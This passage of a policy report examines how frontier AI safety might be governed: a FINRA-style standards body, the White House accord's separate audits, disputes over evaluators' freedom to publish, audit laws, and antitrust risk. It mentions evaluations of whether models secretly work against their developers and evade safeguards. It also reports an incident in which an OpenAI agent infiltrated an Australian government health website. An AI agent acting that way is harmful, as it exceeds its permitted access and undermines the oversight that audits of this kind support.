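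An AI authority without government oversight could copy FINRA's board but not these powers. A developer that disliked a standard could resign and keep releasing models. Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain unspecified. The authority could sign contracts with its members. It could also withhold its certificate from a model, but that would matter only if customers, insurers or cloud providers cared about the certificate.

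Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. FINRA is a private body that writes its own rules, but they need approval from a commission that Congress created, and AI developers cannot create such a commission themselves.

### Separate audits under the White House accord

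On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team oversee these controls, let an outside party assess them, and give the team's and the outside party's reports to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

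None of these steps requires a joint vote, so rivals have no say over how each company carries out the duty it accepted. If Meta is slow to choose an auditor, for example, Anthropic can still hire one. This independence probably helped attract six signatories, including the two companies whose chief executives had objected to a government-backed regulator.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First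 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so the public can check whether the companies meet these dates but cannot rely on a penalty if they miss them.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, each with a different task. Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will study models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

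Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR will publish an analysis of risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed in advance, including user data, legal information and details of how its models are built. It plans to sort evaluators into three tiers, and only some evaluators will be able to publish without its permission.

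These reports may be informative about each company but still tell readers little about which company is safer. Suppose two models each have ten serious flaws, and one developer's auditor finds and reports eight while the other's finds and reports four. A reader who doesn't know how thorough each auditor was would think the second model was twice as safe.

Choosing an auditor also gives a developer some influence over the verdict. If a model is unsafe and each auditor independently has an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer that hires three auditors has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. It could publish that report and withhold the others. To prevent this, the accord could require companies to announce each audit before it begins and to publish every auditor's conclusion.

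### Who decides what an auditor may publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

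Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but one person familiar with past dealings pointed out that these can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

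A developer with the right to redact a report on its own systems can hold a partial veto over the published findings. Disclosing redactions helps, but readers still can't tell whether they hide a trade secret or a serious flaw. An independent reviewer could read the full report and certify that the redactions don't change its conclusion.

The companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might spot a fault that both companies share. It would lose much of that advantage if each of its teams could see only one company's records and could not discuss them with the other team.

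A small set of common tests would make separate audits easier to compare. For example, each auditor could spend a tenth of its budget on the common tests and the rest on whatever worried it most. The companies would still need a decision rule for agreeing on the common tests, but a deadlock would do much less harm because the individual audits would go ahead anyway.

The signatories could reach such an agreement through the accord, since they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Its four commitments include no procedure for settling disagreements. The "minimum internal standards" due in January might be common to all six companies, or each company might write its own.

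### Laws that require an audit

Without an audit law, a developer can respond to a deadlock over testing by doing nothing. Illinois's audit law requires the developers it covers to get an outside audit whether or not their competitors have settled on a common method, so a veto in a joint body can delay a shared standard but can't stop the audits.

A legal duty does not by itself produce comparable results. If the law lets each auditor choose the method, the reports may differ as much as those under the accord. A legislature could let developers propose a joint protocol and have a public agency write one if they failed to agree, as in negotiated rulemaking.

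On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to require developers of frontier models to allow independent evaluation and rapidly report incidents to the authorities. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the duties would cover.

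On the same day, the government released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. The review suggested exploring protections for people who report near misses. The announcement did not specify whether authorities could use a company's incident report against it, which may affect how frank such reports are.

David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was no substitute for law and that generations of models were now weeks apart. That pace is also a problem for audit laws. If a developer released a new model every eight weeks, an annual audit of its latest model would miss five or six of the year's releases. A law could instead require auditors to examine the developer's controls throughout the year and to test any model much more capable than the last.

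### What competition law allows

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the development of AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordination on the pace of development would need a government waiver.

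Shared testing carries less of this risk than an agreement to slow down, but the risk depends on what the standard requires. If five developers agree to test every model for at least 6 weeks, a plaintiff could describe the agreement as a joint delay. An agreement that specifies which tests a model must pass, and lets each developer finish them as fast as it can, would probably be easier to defend.

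In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that the American Gas Association had refused its gas burner a seal of approval although the burner was safer and more efficient than some that had the seal. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that competitors influenced them, and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. A lower court had dismissed the case, but the US Supreme Court ruled that these claims, if true, would amount to an antitrust violation.

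The refusal to supply gas was central to the case. An AI standards authority could create a similar problem if it denied approval to a model and members that are cloud providers then agreed not to host it. Google, a major cloud provider, would be a founder of the planned authority. The authority would reduce this risk if it published its criteria, kept a developer's rivals out of decisions on its models, and let each cloud provider decide for itself how to respond to a failed test.

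*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's widely used electrical code. A manufacturer of plastic pipes for electrical wires proposed that the code permit them. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the producers had not broken its rules, but a jury awarded the manufacturer $3.8 million. The Supreme Court rejected the main producer's claim that the campaign was immune from antitrust law.

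If all 230 recruits voted, the result without them would have been 390 to 164 in favour. Under a two-thirds rule, the steel producers would have needed only 32 recruits to block the change, and under unanimity they would have needed none. Under a stricter decision rule, companies therefore don't need to pack a meeting to keep a rival's product out. But a stricter rule protects better against the opposite abuse, in which a temporary majority adopts a standard that harms a competitor.

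The Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and if procedures keep members' commercial interests from biasing the outcome. The steel producers had followed the association's rules, but that did not make their conduct lawful. So a joint safety body can't assume that a correctly counted vote will protect it, whether its charter requires a majority or unanimity.

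Existing law provides some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of certain joint projects against their harms, and can limit damages if the participants notify the authorities. But Holland & Knight warns that the Act only partially protects agreements on the pace of AI development, and advises companies to involve the government and consider seeking a new exemption from Congress. FINRA has stronger protection because courts have held that close supervision by the SEC can displace antitrust law for some of the conduct the SEC supervises.

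The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. That promise could make federal officials less likely to object to the meetings themselves. But a voluntary accord does not amend the Sherman Act or let the president stop consumers or state governments from suing. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.
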